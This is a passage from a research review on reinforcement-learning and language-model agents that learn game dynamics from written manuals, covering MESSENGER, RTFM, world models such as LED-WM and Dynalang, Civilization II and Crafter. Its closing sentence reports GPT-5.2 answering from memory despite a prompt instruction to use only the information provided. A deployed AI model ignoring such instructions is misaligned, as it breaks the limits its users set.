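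Training in MESSENGER has to balance the penalty on names against the reward, because the penalty can't fall to zero without some loss of reward. The training games tie entities to certain roles, so even a perfectly accurate concept of a role contains some information about which entity has it.

After 30 million steps of training from scratch, the method won 76% of stage-two test games and EMMA won 45%. EMMA did learn the training games this time, winning 96% of them. Without the two penalties, the new network did about as well as the older ones. However, EMMA won 85% of the test games when it trained with its curriculum, so in stage two a good order of training games helped at least as much as the new objective. In stage three, Peng and colleagues' method reached 32% and EMMA reached 10%.

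They also reported that their agent learned much faster in RTFM. It won 86% of games in the hardest 6 by 6 version after 60 million steps in total, while txt2π reached 65% after 250 million. Txt2π's win rate was measured on rules it had trained on, so this comparison is better evidence about how fast the agents learn than about how well they read unseen rules.

### Five tasks, one network

Each of these networks did well on the game it was designed for. *SILG* (Zhong, Hanjie et al., 2021) tests whether such designs work elsewhere by putting five tasks behind a common interface. Only RTFM and MESSENGER have dynamics that change from game to game. NetHack is a dungeon game with short messages about nearby events. In ALFWorld the agent carries out household tasks in a kitchen described in words, and in Touchdown it follows directions through street scenes. People wrote the text for MESSENGER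 and Touchdown, and programs generate most of the rest.

| Task | Shared network, basic | Shared network, best version | Expert people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM, first stage | 88.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MESSENGER, first stage | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| NetHack | 23.8% | 25.4% | 78.1% |
| ALFWorld, new instructions | 21.0% | 23.6% | 100% |
| Touchdown | 9.7% | 14.9% | 61.5% |

The shared network uses the layers of txt2π, and the researchers trained it separately on each task. Giving it a memory of earlier steps helped on most tasks. Other additions mostly helped only on the tasks they were developed for. For example, EMMA's attention reduced overfitting in MESSENGER but made the network worse at learning most of the other tasks. This happened because EMMA builds each entity's representation entirely from the text, which is often incomplete. That is a serious limitation outside games, where nobody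 will describe every object.

### Watching before acting

All these agents rely on sparse, delayed rewards to learn to read. *Improving Policy Learning via Language Dynamics Distillation* (Zhong, Mu and colleagues, 2022) moves part of the learning to an earlier phase in which the agent takes no actions. The network is trained on recordings of play and the accompanying text to predict the next observation. Predicting that the ferry will approach is easier if the network has connected the ferry's symbol to the sentence about the ferry.

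The recordings don't include the player's actions, which makes them cheaper to collect. It also means that the network can't learn the transition function itself. At best it learns an average over what the expert might do,

Σₐ πE(a|s) T(s'|s,a),

where πE is the expert's policy. It can predict what usually happens when an expert plays, but not what would happen if the agent did something foolish.

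The agent then starts from this pretrained network and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. An extra term in the objective penalises the distance between its internal representation of each state and that of a frozen copy of the pretrained network. This keeps the agent from losing what it learned about the text as it trains to maximise reward.

The method outperformed learning from reward alone, pretraining that didn't involve prediction, and two other ways of using the same recordings on all five SILG tasks. Starting from the pretrained network mattered more in MESSENGER, while staying close to the frozen copy mattered more in Touchdown. When Zhong and colleagues removed the messages or captions from pretraining in NetHack and Touchdown, the agents did worse, so the language contributed something beyond the recordings.

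How much trial and error this saves depends on who made the recordings. The researchers used 100,000 recordings of people playing on a public server for NetHack, and 6,500 routes taken by people for Touchdown. A planner with full knowledge of the kitchen produced 21,000 recordings for ALFWorld. For RTFM and MESSENGER, though, the researchers used 10,000 games each, played by agents that had already mastered the task by trial and error. In those two cases, the new agent avoids some exploration only because another agent has already done it.

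Recordings of experts also led to more accurate predictions of expert play than recordings of random play did, especially in NetHack, where a random player never reaches the deeper levels. But experts rarely blunder into enemies, so their games contain few examples of what an enemy does.

### What it took to teach them

| System | Text | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network, Narasimhan and colleagues | Crowd-written, about 36 sentences per game | First game until the policy converged, then further training in the new game |
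| txt2π, Zhong and colleagues | 32 templates written by people, filled in by a program | 250 million frames |
| Attention over tiles, Cao and colleagues | Generated by a program | 5 to 50 million steps per task |
| EMMA, Hanjie and colleagues | 5,316 crowd-written descriptions | Up to 132 hours on one graphics processor, over three stages |
| Concepts, Peng and colleagues | The texts of RTFM and MESSENGER | 30 million steps per setting |
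| Pretraining on recordings, Zhong and colleagues | The texts of the five SILG tasks | 6,500 to 100,000 recordings per task, then reinforcement learning, typically for 3 days and at most about 10 |

The manuals for these games were cheap to produce. Hanjie and colleagues paid 25 cents for each pair of descriptions, so all 5,316 descriptions cost about $665, not counting the templates they collected first. RTFM could generate more than 15 billion different documents from 32 templates. Both methods relied on a program that set the rules of each game and could output them correctly, which a robot's designers don't have for a warehouse.

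Learning to read the manual in RTFM took 250 million frames of training. An episode lasts at most 1,000 frames, so the agent played at least 250,000 games and lost many of them. After training, it can play under new rules without practice, but none of these experiments tested whether reading learned in a simulator would carry over to a physical robot.

*Entity Divider with Language Grounding in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reused EMMA's design in a multi-agent version of MESSENGER. In 2025 Nguyen and Lee argued that mapping a description of the dynamics directly to an action may be too complicated to learn from reward. They moved EMMA's attention into a world model, LED-WM, and added each entity's recent movement to its query, so that the model can distinguish a fleeing mage from a chasing one.

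## World models that predict from a written description

Nguyen and Lee doubted that an agent could easily learn from reward alone to map a description straight to an action. Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, illustrate the difficulty with a household robot that is told "I put the bowls away". If the robot is cleaning up, it should move on to the next job, but if it is serving dinner, it should fetch the bowls. In both cases, it should make the same prediction, that it will see bowls if it opens the cabinet. An agent could therefore learn what the words mean by predicting what it will observe, and work out its actions from those predictions.

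Prediction also gives the agent more to learn from. A game of MESSENGER contains at most a couple of rewards, but a world model can learn at every step from the difference between what it predicted and what happened.

### Games as sequences of tokens

Zhang and colleagues trained their world model in much the same way as a language model, by having it predict the next item in a sequence. They first converted each recorded game into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. At every step, each entity gets three tokens: its identity i, its row h and its column w. With C entities, the tokens for step t are

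(aₜ₋₁, i₁, h₁, w₁, …, i_C, h_C, w_C, rₜ, dₜ),

where aₜ₋₁ is the player's last action, rₜ is the reward and dₜ marks whether the game has ended. Joining up these blocks gives the whole game, which lasts at most 32 steps. This format already separates the entities from one another, which an agent with a camera would have to do for itself.

The model processes the manual with a version of EMMA's attention, which matches the plane's identity token to the sentence about the plane and returns a vector for the movement and role that the sentence describes. The model adds this vector to the identity token and passes the sequence to a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The Transformer has no other access to the manual, so it receives the plane's description only as part of the plane's token. But it still receives the identity, which the policy network of Hanjie and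 colleagues discarded. It could therefore learn that mages usually chase the player and rely on that instead of the text.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/n) Σⱼ ln p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, ℓ),

where ℓ is the manual and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of a recorded game. Suppose the ferry chases the player and really does move to row 5. If the model gave row 5 a probability of 0.9, this token adds 0.11 to the sum, and if it gave 0.1, the token adds 2.30. The loss skips the player's actions, which the model does not have to predict, and the opening state. Zhang and colleagues recorded 1,536 different games 66 times each, which makes 101,376 recordings, and trained each model for 24 hours on one graphics processor.

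### Three degrees of novelty

Their benchmark, MESSENGER-WM, tests whether a model can simulate games that recombine familiar properties. Take a game in which a hound chases the player and is the enemy, a whale chases the player and has the message, and a queen stands still and is the goal. It could belong to any of three settings, depending on the training games:

- **NewCombo (easy):** the hound, whale and queen never appeared together, but each had the same role and movement as it has now.
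- **NewAttr (medium):** the three did appear together, but each now has a different role, a different movement or both.
- **NewAll (hard):** the three never appeared together, and each has something new about it.

In NewCombo, a model can get some way by remembering how each entity usually behaves. In the other two settings, those memories mislead it.

Zhang and colleagues compared their model with four others. One had no manual. Another was a standard Transformer, which could attend to any word of the manual when predicting each token. A third used ChatGPT to identify which entity each sentence was about, but still had to learn what the rest of the sentence meant. The last received a perfect summary of each sentence, such as "mage fleeing goal", and served as an upper bound on performance.

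To test the simulations, the researchers gave each model the opening state of a recorded game and the player's actions, and let it generate everything else until it predicted the end. Mistakes can accumulate because the model bases each prediction on the state it predicted before. If a model has an independent 98% chance of getting each step right, it has only a 52% chance of getting 32 steps in a row right. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges.

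In the hard setting, the results were:

| World model | Loss | Distance error | Reward precision | Ending precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manual | 0.19 | 3.00 | 15% | 28% |
| Standard Transformer | 0.16 | 1.68 | 50% | 62% |
| Sentences matched by ChatGPT | 0.16 | 2.89 | 25% | 45% |
| Sentences matched by EMMA | 0.13 | 1.29 | 70% | 71% |
| Perfect summaries | 0.12 | 0.92 | 77% | 79% |

The distance error is the average difference between the real and simulated distances from the player to an entity. Reward precision is the share of the model's predicted non-zero rewards that were correct, and ending precision is the share of its predicted endings that were correct. The differences in loss look small because many tokens are easy to predict without the manual, such as the identity of an entity that was there a moment ago. Whether a simulated game resembles the real one depends on how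 well the model predicts the few tokens that require the manual.

Excluding the model with perfect summaries, the model with EMMA did best in all three settings. In the easy setting, it predicted both rewards and endings with 88% precision, while the model without the manual reached 39% for rewards and 51% for endings. In one hard game, the model without the manual mistook a whale carrying the message for an enemy and predicted that touching it would end the game. An agent that trusted this prediction would avoid the message it needed to collect. If the model instead mistook an enemy for the message, the agent would run into the enemy.

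Even the model with EMMA got 30% of its reward predictions wrong in the hard setting. Precision also ignores events the model fails to predict. A model that correctly predicted one collision and missed nine others would have 100% precision, although the nine it missed are the ones that would damage a robot.

Still, the manual reduced how much of a game a model needed to see. The model with EMMA predicted the rest of a game better after one step than the model without a manual did after a third of the game.

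The standard Transformer's performance varied with the random values it started from. Some training runs did as well as the model with EMMA, and others did as badly as a model with no manual. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Transformer's attention isn't constrained enough. It can fit the training games by linking a token to the right sentence, but also by memorising that mages never stand still, and nothing in the design favours the first solution. EMMA builds in the assumption that each entity has its own sentence. This didn't remove the problem entirely, since the researchers' own model also failed to generalise with their software's default starting values, and they had to borrow a different scheme for setting them.

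The poor result with ChatGPT is more surprising. ChatGPT matched all three sentences correctly in 88% of the hard test games, so its mistakes can explain only part of the gap between 25% and 77% reward precision. The world model must also have had trouble learning what the remaining words meant. Zhang and colleagues think that learning to find the names and attributes together may work better than learning the attributes alone. They used a version of ChatGPT from May 2023. A current language model could probably produce nearly perfect summaries, which would bring the results close to those in the bottom row of the table.

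### Words as part of the stream

Zhang and colleagues gave their model the whole manual before the game. Lin and colleagues wanted an agent that could take in language while it acts, as people do. Their agent, Dynalang, extends DreamerV3, a general-purpose model-based agent. At each step it receives one image and one token of text, and an encoder compresses both into a code zₜ. A recurrent network with memory hₜ then predicts the next code:

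ẑₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁ = seq(zₜ, hₜ, aₜ).

Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the code that the encoder computes once the next image and token arrive. The codes must also contain enough information to reconstruct the image, token and reward, and to tell whether the episode continues. Suppose the agent receives the sentence "the bottle is in the living room" and enters that room 30 steps later. It can predict the bottle if its memory still contains the sentence, so training encourages it to remember the sentence and link the word to the object. The policy is trained separately, on imagined sequences of 15 steps.

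Lin and colleagues built a small simulated home, HomeGrid, in which agents fetch objects and put them into bins. Each bin opens with only one of three actions (pedalling, grasping or lifting), and the correct action changes between episodes. A wrong action breaks the bin, and one of the two bins stays broken for the rest of the episode. An agent that guesses has a two in three chance of breaking a bin on its first attempt. A hint about the dynamics gives the correct action.

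Dynalang scored higher with these hints than with task instructions alone, and it also benefited from hints about where things were and from being told to turn around. R2D2, a model-free agent given the same text, did worse as the language became more varied. However, these results come from only two training runs, and the scores don't measure how many broken bins the hints prevented. Dynalang also had to learn what the hints meant by itself, over 50 million steps, or at least 500,000 episodes, with no limit on how many bins it could break.

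Ordinary text can replace some of this practice. Lin and colleagues trained Dynalang on two million short children's stories before it played MESSENGER. In stage two of the game, it did better than a version that used word representations from a pretrained language model. The stories contained nothing about the game, but they gave the agent a head start in processing sentences.

Dynalang also outperformed EMMA in MESSENGER and made progress in stage three, which EMMA couldn't learn, but Lin and colleagues measured this on the training games. Nguyen and Lee retrained Dynalang with the published code and tested it on unseen games, where its win rates were 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 in the three stages. Their table gives the other agents' win rates as percentages but doesn't state a unit for these, so they could mean 3% or 4% of games, or only a few games in 10,000. Either way, Dynalang did far worse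 in stage one than an agent that walks up to an entity at random, which could win one game in three. Something may have gone wrong in the retraining, or Dynalang may have memorised which entities play which roles, which would mislead it in the test games. Nguyen and Lee favour a related explanation, that Dynalang has no explicit mechanism for matching sentences to entities.

### Searching ahead with a manual

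Reader (Dainese, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) is an agent that uses a world model to plan rather than to train a policy. It plays RTFM, the game in which the agent must work out from a document which monster to fight and which weapon to use.

Reader's world model has separate parts for movement and reward. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, with no access to the manual, because the monsters in RTFM move by the same rule in every game. A reward model predicts

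p(rₜ₊₁ | sₜ, sₜ₊₁, aₜ, m, g),

where m is the manual and g the goal. Including the next state sₜ₊₁ makes the reward easier to learn. Whether the agent bumps into a monster depends partly on chance, but once the model knows that a fight has taken place, the manual determines who wins. The reward model reuses most of txt2π, the network that Zhong and colleagues designed for the same game.

Reader plans by Monte Carlo tree search, running 400 simulations before each move. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, every simulated outcome could differ slightly, and the search would then never return to the same state or build up averages. The transition model therefore describes each outcome with two codes, each chosen from a set of 32. An action then has at most 1,024 possible outcomes, and the search can revisit the likely ones.

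Dainese and colleagues trained Reader on about a million frames of recorded play for each version of the game. They compared it with txt2π, without the curriculum of easier games that txt2π had originally used, and with the same kind of search using the game's true rules. Four of their eight versions show the pattern:

| Version of RTFM | txt2π, 1 million frames | txt2π, 100 million frames | Reader, 1 million frames | Search with true rules |
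|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monster, template sentences | 38% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| One monster, varied wording, shuffled | 42% | 50% | 63% | 97% |
| Two monsters, template sentences | 9% | 24% | 50% | 83% |
| Two monsters, varied wording, shuffled | 8% | 24% | 24% | 83% |

In the easiest version, Reader matched txt2π with a hundredth of the experience. In the hardest, it won 24% of games, the same rate as an agent that guesses both the monster and the weapon. Search with the true rules won 83%, so most of the failure must come from the learned model. The problem is probably in how it interprets the written description, since the monsters move the same way in all the two-monster versions. With a curriculum and 250 million frames, txt2π had won 55% of games with unseen rules in an even harder version.

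Reader beat search with the true rules in the easiest version because of a fault in its model. In a sample of situations where a fatal collision was possible, Reader estimated a 95% chance that the game would end, while the true chance was 78%. Its training data contained extra copies of the moves that ended games, so the model overestimated how often monsters step towards the agent. Reader therefore kept its distance, while the search with accurate probabilities sometimes took a risky short cut to a weapon. The benefit was accidental, and an error in the other direction would have made the agent reckless. But the result suggests that designers could deliberately make a world model overestimate the risk of collisions.

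The search also makes the agent's reasoning easier to check. Dainese and colleagues swapped two facts in a manual, so that gleaming weapons beat fire monsters instead of poison ones, and Reader changed its planned route to pick up the gleaming axe. However, one prediction takes about 12 milliseconds, so 400 simulations take nearly five seconds if they run one after another and need only one prediction each. Nguyen and Lee object that this is too slow for many applications.

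In a later blog post, also titled *Reader*, Dainese called the progress on the hardest tasks insufficient and doubted the strategy of tailoring a method to one toy problem in the hope of scaling it up. Dainese now considers pretrained models the most promising route to generalisation. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) had language models write the world model as a program, and tested this on a simplified RTFM with a fixed manual and stationary monsters. *Select-to-Act* (2026), which cites Reader as an early step, still calls the use of language to instruct reinforcement learning agents relatively underexplored.

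### LED-WM

Nguyen and Lee wanted an agent that could play unseen games immediately, without a search before each move or expert demonstrations. Their model, LED-WM, keeps most of DreamerV3 but replaces its encoder, which turns each observation into a code, with one that matches entities to sentences.

For each entity, the encoder starts with a vector for its symbol and a record of how it has moved. The record contains one number per step,

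Dᵢᵗ = (direction from the agent to entity i) · (direction of entity i's last move),

with both directions expressed as vectors of length 1. The number is 1 if the entity moved directly away from the agent, −1 if it moved directly towards the agent, and 0 if it moved sideways. A small network combines the symbol and the record into a query, and attention then finds the matching sentence much as in EMMA. The encoder puts the resulting vector in the entity's cell on the grid. Two mages that move differently therefore get different queries.

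Nguyen and Lee also removed the part of DreamerV3 that reconstructs the observation, because it made the policy worse at unseen games. To make up for the lost training signal, LED-WM predicts rewards and game endings several steps ahead. Without the reconstruction, the model cannot render its imagined games for people to view.

As the agent improved, it won nearly all its games, so the world model had few recent examples of losing. Nguyen and Lee corrected for this by multiplying part of each game's training loss by √(N/n), where N is the number of stored games and n is the number with the same final score as that game. If 900 of 1,000 stored games are wins with one score and the other 100 are defeats with another, each win has a weight of 1.05 and each defeat 3.16.

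On MESSENGER-WM, where a win scores 1.5 and any other result scores at least −1, the policy averaged 1.31 points in NewCombo, 1.15 in NewAttr and 1.16 in NewAll. The NewAll average means that the agent won at most about 86% of those games. The best policies that Zhang and colleagues trained in their world model, with an expert's help, scored 1.18, 0.96 and 0.62. The comparison isn't quite even, because LED-WM's agent collected its own data and had much more of it, while the other policies trained in a fixed world model.

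The original MESSENGER was harder for LED-WM, which won every test game in stage one but only 51.6% in stage two. Peng and colleagues' method, which penalises false associations, had won 76% in stage two. All the training games in stage two have one entity that chases, one that flees and one that stands still, while a test game may have three chasers. LED-WM won 96.6% in a version of stage two whose test games kept the training pattern, so the new combinations of movements seem to account for most of the losses. Nguyen and Lee suggest adding a penalty like Peng and colleagues'. LED-WM's use of movement might also contribute. Because every training game has exactly one chaser, the encoder could learn to match an entity to its sentence by movement alone, which fails when all three entities chase. This is less likely in MESSENGER-WM, whose training games are more varied.

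In stage three, LED-WM won 35% of games, slightly more than the 32% for Peng and colleagues' method. Its average score was −0.11, which, given its win rate, implies an average of almost −1 in the games it failed to win. Picking up the message earns half a point, so it can't have picked up the message in most of those games.

A good world model should let a policy practise a new game before playing it. Nguyen and Lee used LED-WM to simulate 60 games from the opening state and the manual. If the policy's average simulated score fell below a threshold, they trained it for another 2,000 steps, with 60 more simulated games at each step. In the easier form of stage two, its score in the real game rose from 1.448 to 1.451, but it had little room to improve. In stage three, where it had much more room, its score rose only from −0.11 to −0.01, with an uncertainty of 0.12. This may be partly because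 the policy had already learned from the same world model. If the model misidentifies the enemy as the goal, more practice in its simulated games repeats the error.

### How much real experience the models needed

A policy that trains in an imagined game can't hurt anything, but the world model first has to learn from a real one.

| System | Experience in the real game | Who played |
|---|---|---|
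| Zhang and colleagues | 101,376 games of at most 32 steps | Five scripted policies |
| Reader | About 1 million frames, or 200,000 games, per version | Random play and a planner with the true rules |
| Dynalang | 50 million steps in HomeGrid; 1, 25 and 50 million in the three stages of MESSENGER | The agent itself |
| LED-WM | 1 million steps in stage one, 10 million in stage two and in MESSENGER-WM, 20 million in stage three | The agent itself |

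These MESSENGER games last at most 32 steps, so LED-WM's 10 million training steps amount to at least 312,500 games, and its 20 million to at least 625,000. Peng and colleagues trained their model-free agent for 30 million steps per setting. In stage two, LED-WM used a third as many steps but won fewer games.

This experience has to include failures, like those of the scripted policy that runs into the enemy. Reader's recordings of the two-monster game include about 123,000 defeats. When Dainese and colleagues changed the mixture so that three quarters of the recordings came from the planner, which seldom lost, Reader's average win rate fell from 59% to 54%. They suspect Reader then had too few examples of losing a fight with the wrong weapon. The weights in LED-WM address the same shortage.

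In all these systems, the agent does its unsafe exploration in the training games instead of the new game. This helps if the training games are simulations that are easy to run and what the agent learns carries over. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that real environments may offer neither easy interaction that can be reset nor an accurate simulator.

### Images and robots

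More recent world models use language with much richer observations. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) built a world model on a small pretrained language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and trained it on simulations, recordings of a real robot, videos and edited images. Robots record their actions as numbers whose meaning varies from one machine to the next, so *LaLa-World* converted them into sentences such as "move 2 left and 4 up" to let a single model learn from all the data. The agent plans by describing possible actions in words, predicting how the scene would look after each and choosing the sequence that ends closest to a picture of the goal. On five simulated tasks it succeeded 72.1% of the time on average, against 64.6% for the best earlier method, which used a separate model for each domain. On the real robot data it scored 40.2, slightly below that method's 43.0.

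Such a model can learn from recordings made for other purposes, so its designers don't need to collect all of them with a new robot. But its sentences describe what the robot does or how a picture changes. "Move 2 left" specifies the action a in T(s'|s,a). "The floor is slippery" would change T itself, but Song and colleagues did not train on sentences written to describe the environment's dynamics.

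## Learning from manuals written for people

The agents described so far mostly learned from text that researchers had commissioned or generated. Many games already have manuals written for human players, and an agent that can use them gets a description of the dynamics with almost no extra human work. But these manuals are much harder to use than the ones in MESSENGER because they are longer, rarely have one sentence per object, and mix rules with strategy tips, menu options and trademark notices.

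### Searching with the Civilization II manual

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) uses the official manual of Civilization II, a strategy game in which players build cities, develop technologies and conquer their rivals. The manual has 2,083 sentences. Some describe the game's dynamics, such as "Phalanxes are twice as effective at defending cities as warriors". Others contain advice, such as building cities on grassland with a river.

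A player typically controls about 18 units with 15 possible actions each, which makes roughly 10²¹ combinations per turn. To make this manageable, the researchers had the agent choose each unit's action separately. Before every real turn, the agent played 500 simulated continuations of 20 turns and measured the result of each as the ratio of the two players' scores. From these results it learned a function Q(s,a), which estimates the value of action a in state s, and used Q to pick better actions in later simulations.

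The manual affects the search through Q. For each possible action, a network first selects one sentence yᵢ from the manual d, with probability

p(yᵢ|s,a,d) = exp(u·φ(yᵢ,s,a,d)) / Σₖ exp(u·φ(yₖ,s,a,d)).

Here φ is a list of features that pair words in the sentence with facts about the game, and u holds the learned weights. The network then labels each word of the sentence as describing an action, describing a state or neither. Finally it computes

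Q(s,a) = w·f(s,a,yᵢ,zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the labelling, w is another set of learned weights and f lists combinations such as "the action is to irrigate, and the sentence has 'irrigate' as an action word".

After each simulation, the agent adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared difference between Q and the result. If irrigating leads to high scores, the agent learns to associate the action with the word "irrigate" and with sentences that contain it. Nobody has to mark which sentences are relevant. The agent discards what it has learned after each turn because the best strategy changes so much during a game.

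Branavan and colleagues tested the agent against the computer opponent in Freeciv, an open-source version of the game:

| Agent | Wins within 100 turns | Wins in full games |
|---|---|---|
| With the manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |
| With the manual's words scrambled | 40.3% | not tested |
| No text, similar network | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| No text, simpler linear function | 17.3% | 24.8% |

The scrambled manual is the most informative comparison. It contains the same words in a random order, so the network is just as large but has no meaningful sentences to use. It still raised the win rate by 14.2 points over the similar network without text. This gain is about half of the manual's total benefit and probably comes from the larger network. The remaining 13.4 points are a better estimate of what the agent gained from reading.

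In another test, the researchers mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The agent selected a sentence from the manual 71.8% of the time overall and 94.2% of the time in the first 25 turns, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate fell later in the game, probably because the manual is for beginners and has little advice about that stage. An agent that lost access to the manual after turn 50 won 53.3% of games, almost exactly as many as one that kept it.

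These win rates replace the higher ones that Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2011) reported in an earlier paper with the same title, where the agent won over 78% of full games. They later discovered that a bug made Freeciv crash more often in games the agent was losing, which had inflated the win rates of every method.

The manual made trial and error more productive but didn't replace it. Over 100 turns of the real game, the agent simulated 50,000 continuations, totaling a million turns. These couldn't harm its position in the real game because the researchers ran them on exact copies of Freeciv. However, the design is specific to one game, and *Read and Reap the Rewards* criticizes it for having many features handcrafted for Civilization II.

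### Turning an Atari manual into rewards

*Read and Reap the Rewards* uses pretrained language models instead, so the agent doesn't have to learn to read by playing. Its method, Read and Reward, starts with a model that answers questions by copying passages from a text. This model receives the manual in chunks, along with general questions such as "What is the objective of the game?" The method also selects ten important objects by how often their names occur, and adds a question for each about what happens when the player hits it. For the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, the answer is "She gets gobbled up".

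The program gives these questions and answers to a second language model, along with the question of whether the player should hit a ghost to win. If "yes" is more probable than "no", touching a ghost adds 5 points to the reward, and otherwise it subtracts 5. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent then plays the game. Whenever the box around an object overlaps the box around the player, the agent receives the extra reward along with any reward from the game.

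The second model is necessary because manuals often don't state the conclusions a reader needs to draw. The manual for Skiing explains that the player loses time by hitting a tree and that the aim is to finish quickly. A person immediately concludes that trees are bad, but the first model has no passage to copy that says so.

The researchers tested the method on Skiing, Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. In the last three, they made learning harder by withholding the score until the end of the game. Under these conditions, Agent57, a strong Atari learner, scored higher with the manual than without it: 0 versus −23 in Tennis, 1,000 versus 708 in Ms. Pac-Man, and 38 versus 2 in Breakout.

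They also measured how soon Agent57 with the manual could match what it achieved in a million steps without it. It needed 600,000 steps in Tennis, 510,000 in Ms. Pac-Man and 8,911 in Breakout, which makes it 1.67, 2 and 112 times faster. The paper's text presents these as results with normal scoring, but the table's caption specifies delayed scoring. If the caption is right, Agent57 without the manual had probably learned almost nothing in Breakout, so its score was easy to match and the figure of 112 would be much less impressive. With normal scoring, the manual sped up training but did not raise the final scores.

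The manual contributes only one yes-or-no answer per object. Short gameplay summaries from Wikipedia led to the same scores as the official manuals, and someone who had played the game could supply the answers in a minute. The answers also can't change during play. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player can eat ghosts after swallowing an energy pill, but the method keeps the same answer for ghosts throughout.

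For safety, the timing of the reward matters more. The agent loses 5 points only after it hits a tree, so the manual's warning doesn't prevent the first collision. The agent still has to hit trees to learn to avoid them, though it may need fewer collisions because each one now has an immediate penalty.

The method also needs the positions of objects. In Skiing, it found them from the images alone. One network, trained on 50,000 random observations, found the objects, and another matched them to words from the manual. Sometimes the first network merged the skier and a tree into one object, so the agent received no penalty for the collision. The agent's final performance was 60% better than random play but well below that of Agent57, which trained on 80 billion frames. The manuals already existed, but linking their text to the screen in the other three games took human work. The researchers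 labelled about 15 frames by hand and used them to calculate object positions from the game's memory.

### Playing Crafter from a research paper

In *SPRING*, several of the same researchers (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) then had GPT-4 play Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, without any training in the game. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as drinking water and making a stone pickaxe, and many depend on earlier ones. GPT-4's manual was the source file of the academic paper that introduced the game.

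A language model first checks each paragraph of the paper for information that would help a player. It then uses the relevant paragraphs to list the game's objectives, objects and actions, and their requirements, and removes duplicates. At every step of the game, GPT-4 receives this list and a description of the screen, which a separate program writes by recognising the game's images.

GPT-4 then answers nine fixed questions, including what is nearby, whether the last action succeeded, which tasks are most urgent and whether the player meets the requirements for each action. The last question is which currently possible action is best, and the agent carries out that action. Each question comes with only the earlier answers it depends on. When GPT-4 got all the earlier answers in one list, it tended to ignore some, and the average reward fell from 12.3 to 4.3.

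| Player | Score | Reward | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 | not applicable |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 27.3% | 12.3 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 | 1 million |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 | 0 |

The reward is 1 for each achievement the player unlocks in a game, plus or minus 0.1 for each health point gained or lost. The score is

S = exp((1/N) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1,

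where sᵢ is the percentage of games in which the player unlocks achievement i and N is 22. This formula favours variety. If there were only two achievements, an agent that always unlocked one and never the other would score √101 − 1, or about 9%, while an agent that unlocked each of them half the time would score 50%. Both would earn the same reward. SPRING's large lead over DreamerV3 in score therefore comes mostly from reaching achievements that DreamerV3 rarely or never reached. Its lead in reward is within the margin of error, and it comes from only five games.

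Even so, SPRING matched a trained agent without that agent's million steps of practice or the deaths they involved. The text was essential, since GPT-4 without the summary earned a reward of 0.5, less than random play. A capable model was essential too. GPT-3.5 earned only 3.3 with the full summary. The result may also be fragile. *AgentKit (2024)* reran SPRING with GPT-4-turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, and got worse results, possibly because the new model was worse at spatial reasoning. A long game could cost $270 at 2023 prices.

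### What manuals leave out

People who write manuals rely on what readers already know or can easily find out. *SmartPlay (2023)* points out that the summary of the Crafter paper omits the amounts of material needed for two important items, a crafting table (2 pieces of wood) and a furnace (8 stones). A human player would learn these after a failed attempt or two. The Crafter paper also doesn't discuss any benefit of placing a stone on the ground. SPRING never placed one, although doing so is one of the 22 achievements and agents that explore at random often do it by accident.

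A pretrained model can fill some of these gaps because it has learned from the same kinds of text as human readers. Wu and colleagues deleted the two lines of the summary about needing a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs for 11 later achievements. The average reward fell to 9.4, but GPT-4 worked out what was missing after several failures. The researchers describe this as guessing and trying, though GPT-4 may also have remembered that making a pickaxe in Minecraft requires a crafting table.

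### Reading or remembering

If a model can recall Minecraft from its training data, it might also recall Crafter, which would make its performance poor evidence that it can learn from a manual. Wu and colleagues argue that Crafter was new to GPT-4 because the model's training data ended in September 2021. But the Crafter paper appeared that same month, so the dates leave little margin. The reward of 0.5 without the summary is stronger evidence that the game was new to GPT-4, since a model that had learned the game in training should have done better than random play.

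Memory is a much bigger problem for famous games. *OmniGameArena (2026)* found that a model could recognise many games in existing benchmarks from screenshots and recall how they worked. *GameBoyWorlds (2026)* asked several models 100 questions about each of four Pokémon games. All the models did far better on the two official games than on the two less documented ones, where strong and weak models differed much less.

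Changing the names doesn't solve this. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory (2026)* disguised tic-tac-toe by leaving out its name and replacing X and O with B and W. Models often recognised it from the rules alone, and they played about as well as before.

*TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) converted the states of 23 Atari games into text for three small language models. In one condition the models also received a summary of the game's manual, and in another a record of expert play. This extra knowledge more than doubled performance on average, but performance stayed below 10% of the human level in over 90% of the combinations tested. The manuals may also have been in the models' training data, since they have long been available online.

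The effect of memory is easier to see when researchers take the manual away. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) used the 2015 video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which players defuse a bomb by following a manual of arbitrary rules about wires, buttons and symbols. Normally one player sees the bomb and another has the manual. The researchers gave a single model access to both in one experiment and withheld the manual in another.

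On bombs with one puzzle, the five models succeeded 25.1% of the time on average with the manual and 16.9% without it, a difference of 8.2 percentage points. Random play succeeded 2.7% of the time, so comparing the models with the manual only to random play would have overstated the benefit of reading it as 22.4 points. GPT-5.2 solved all ten wire puzzles without the manual, despite an instruction in its prompt to use only the information provided.

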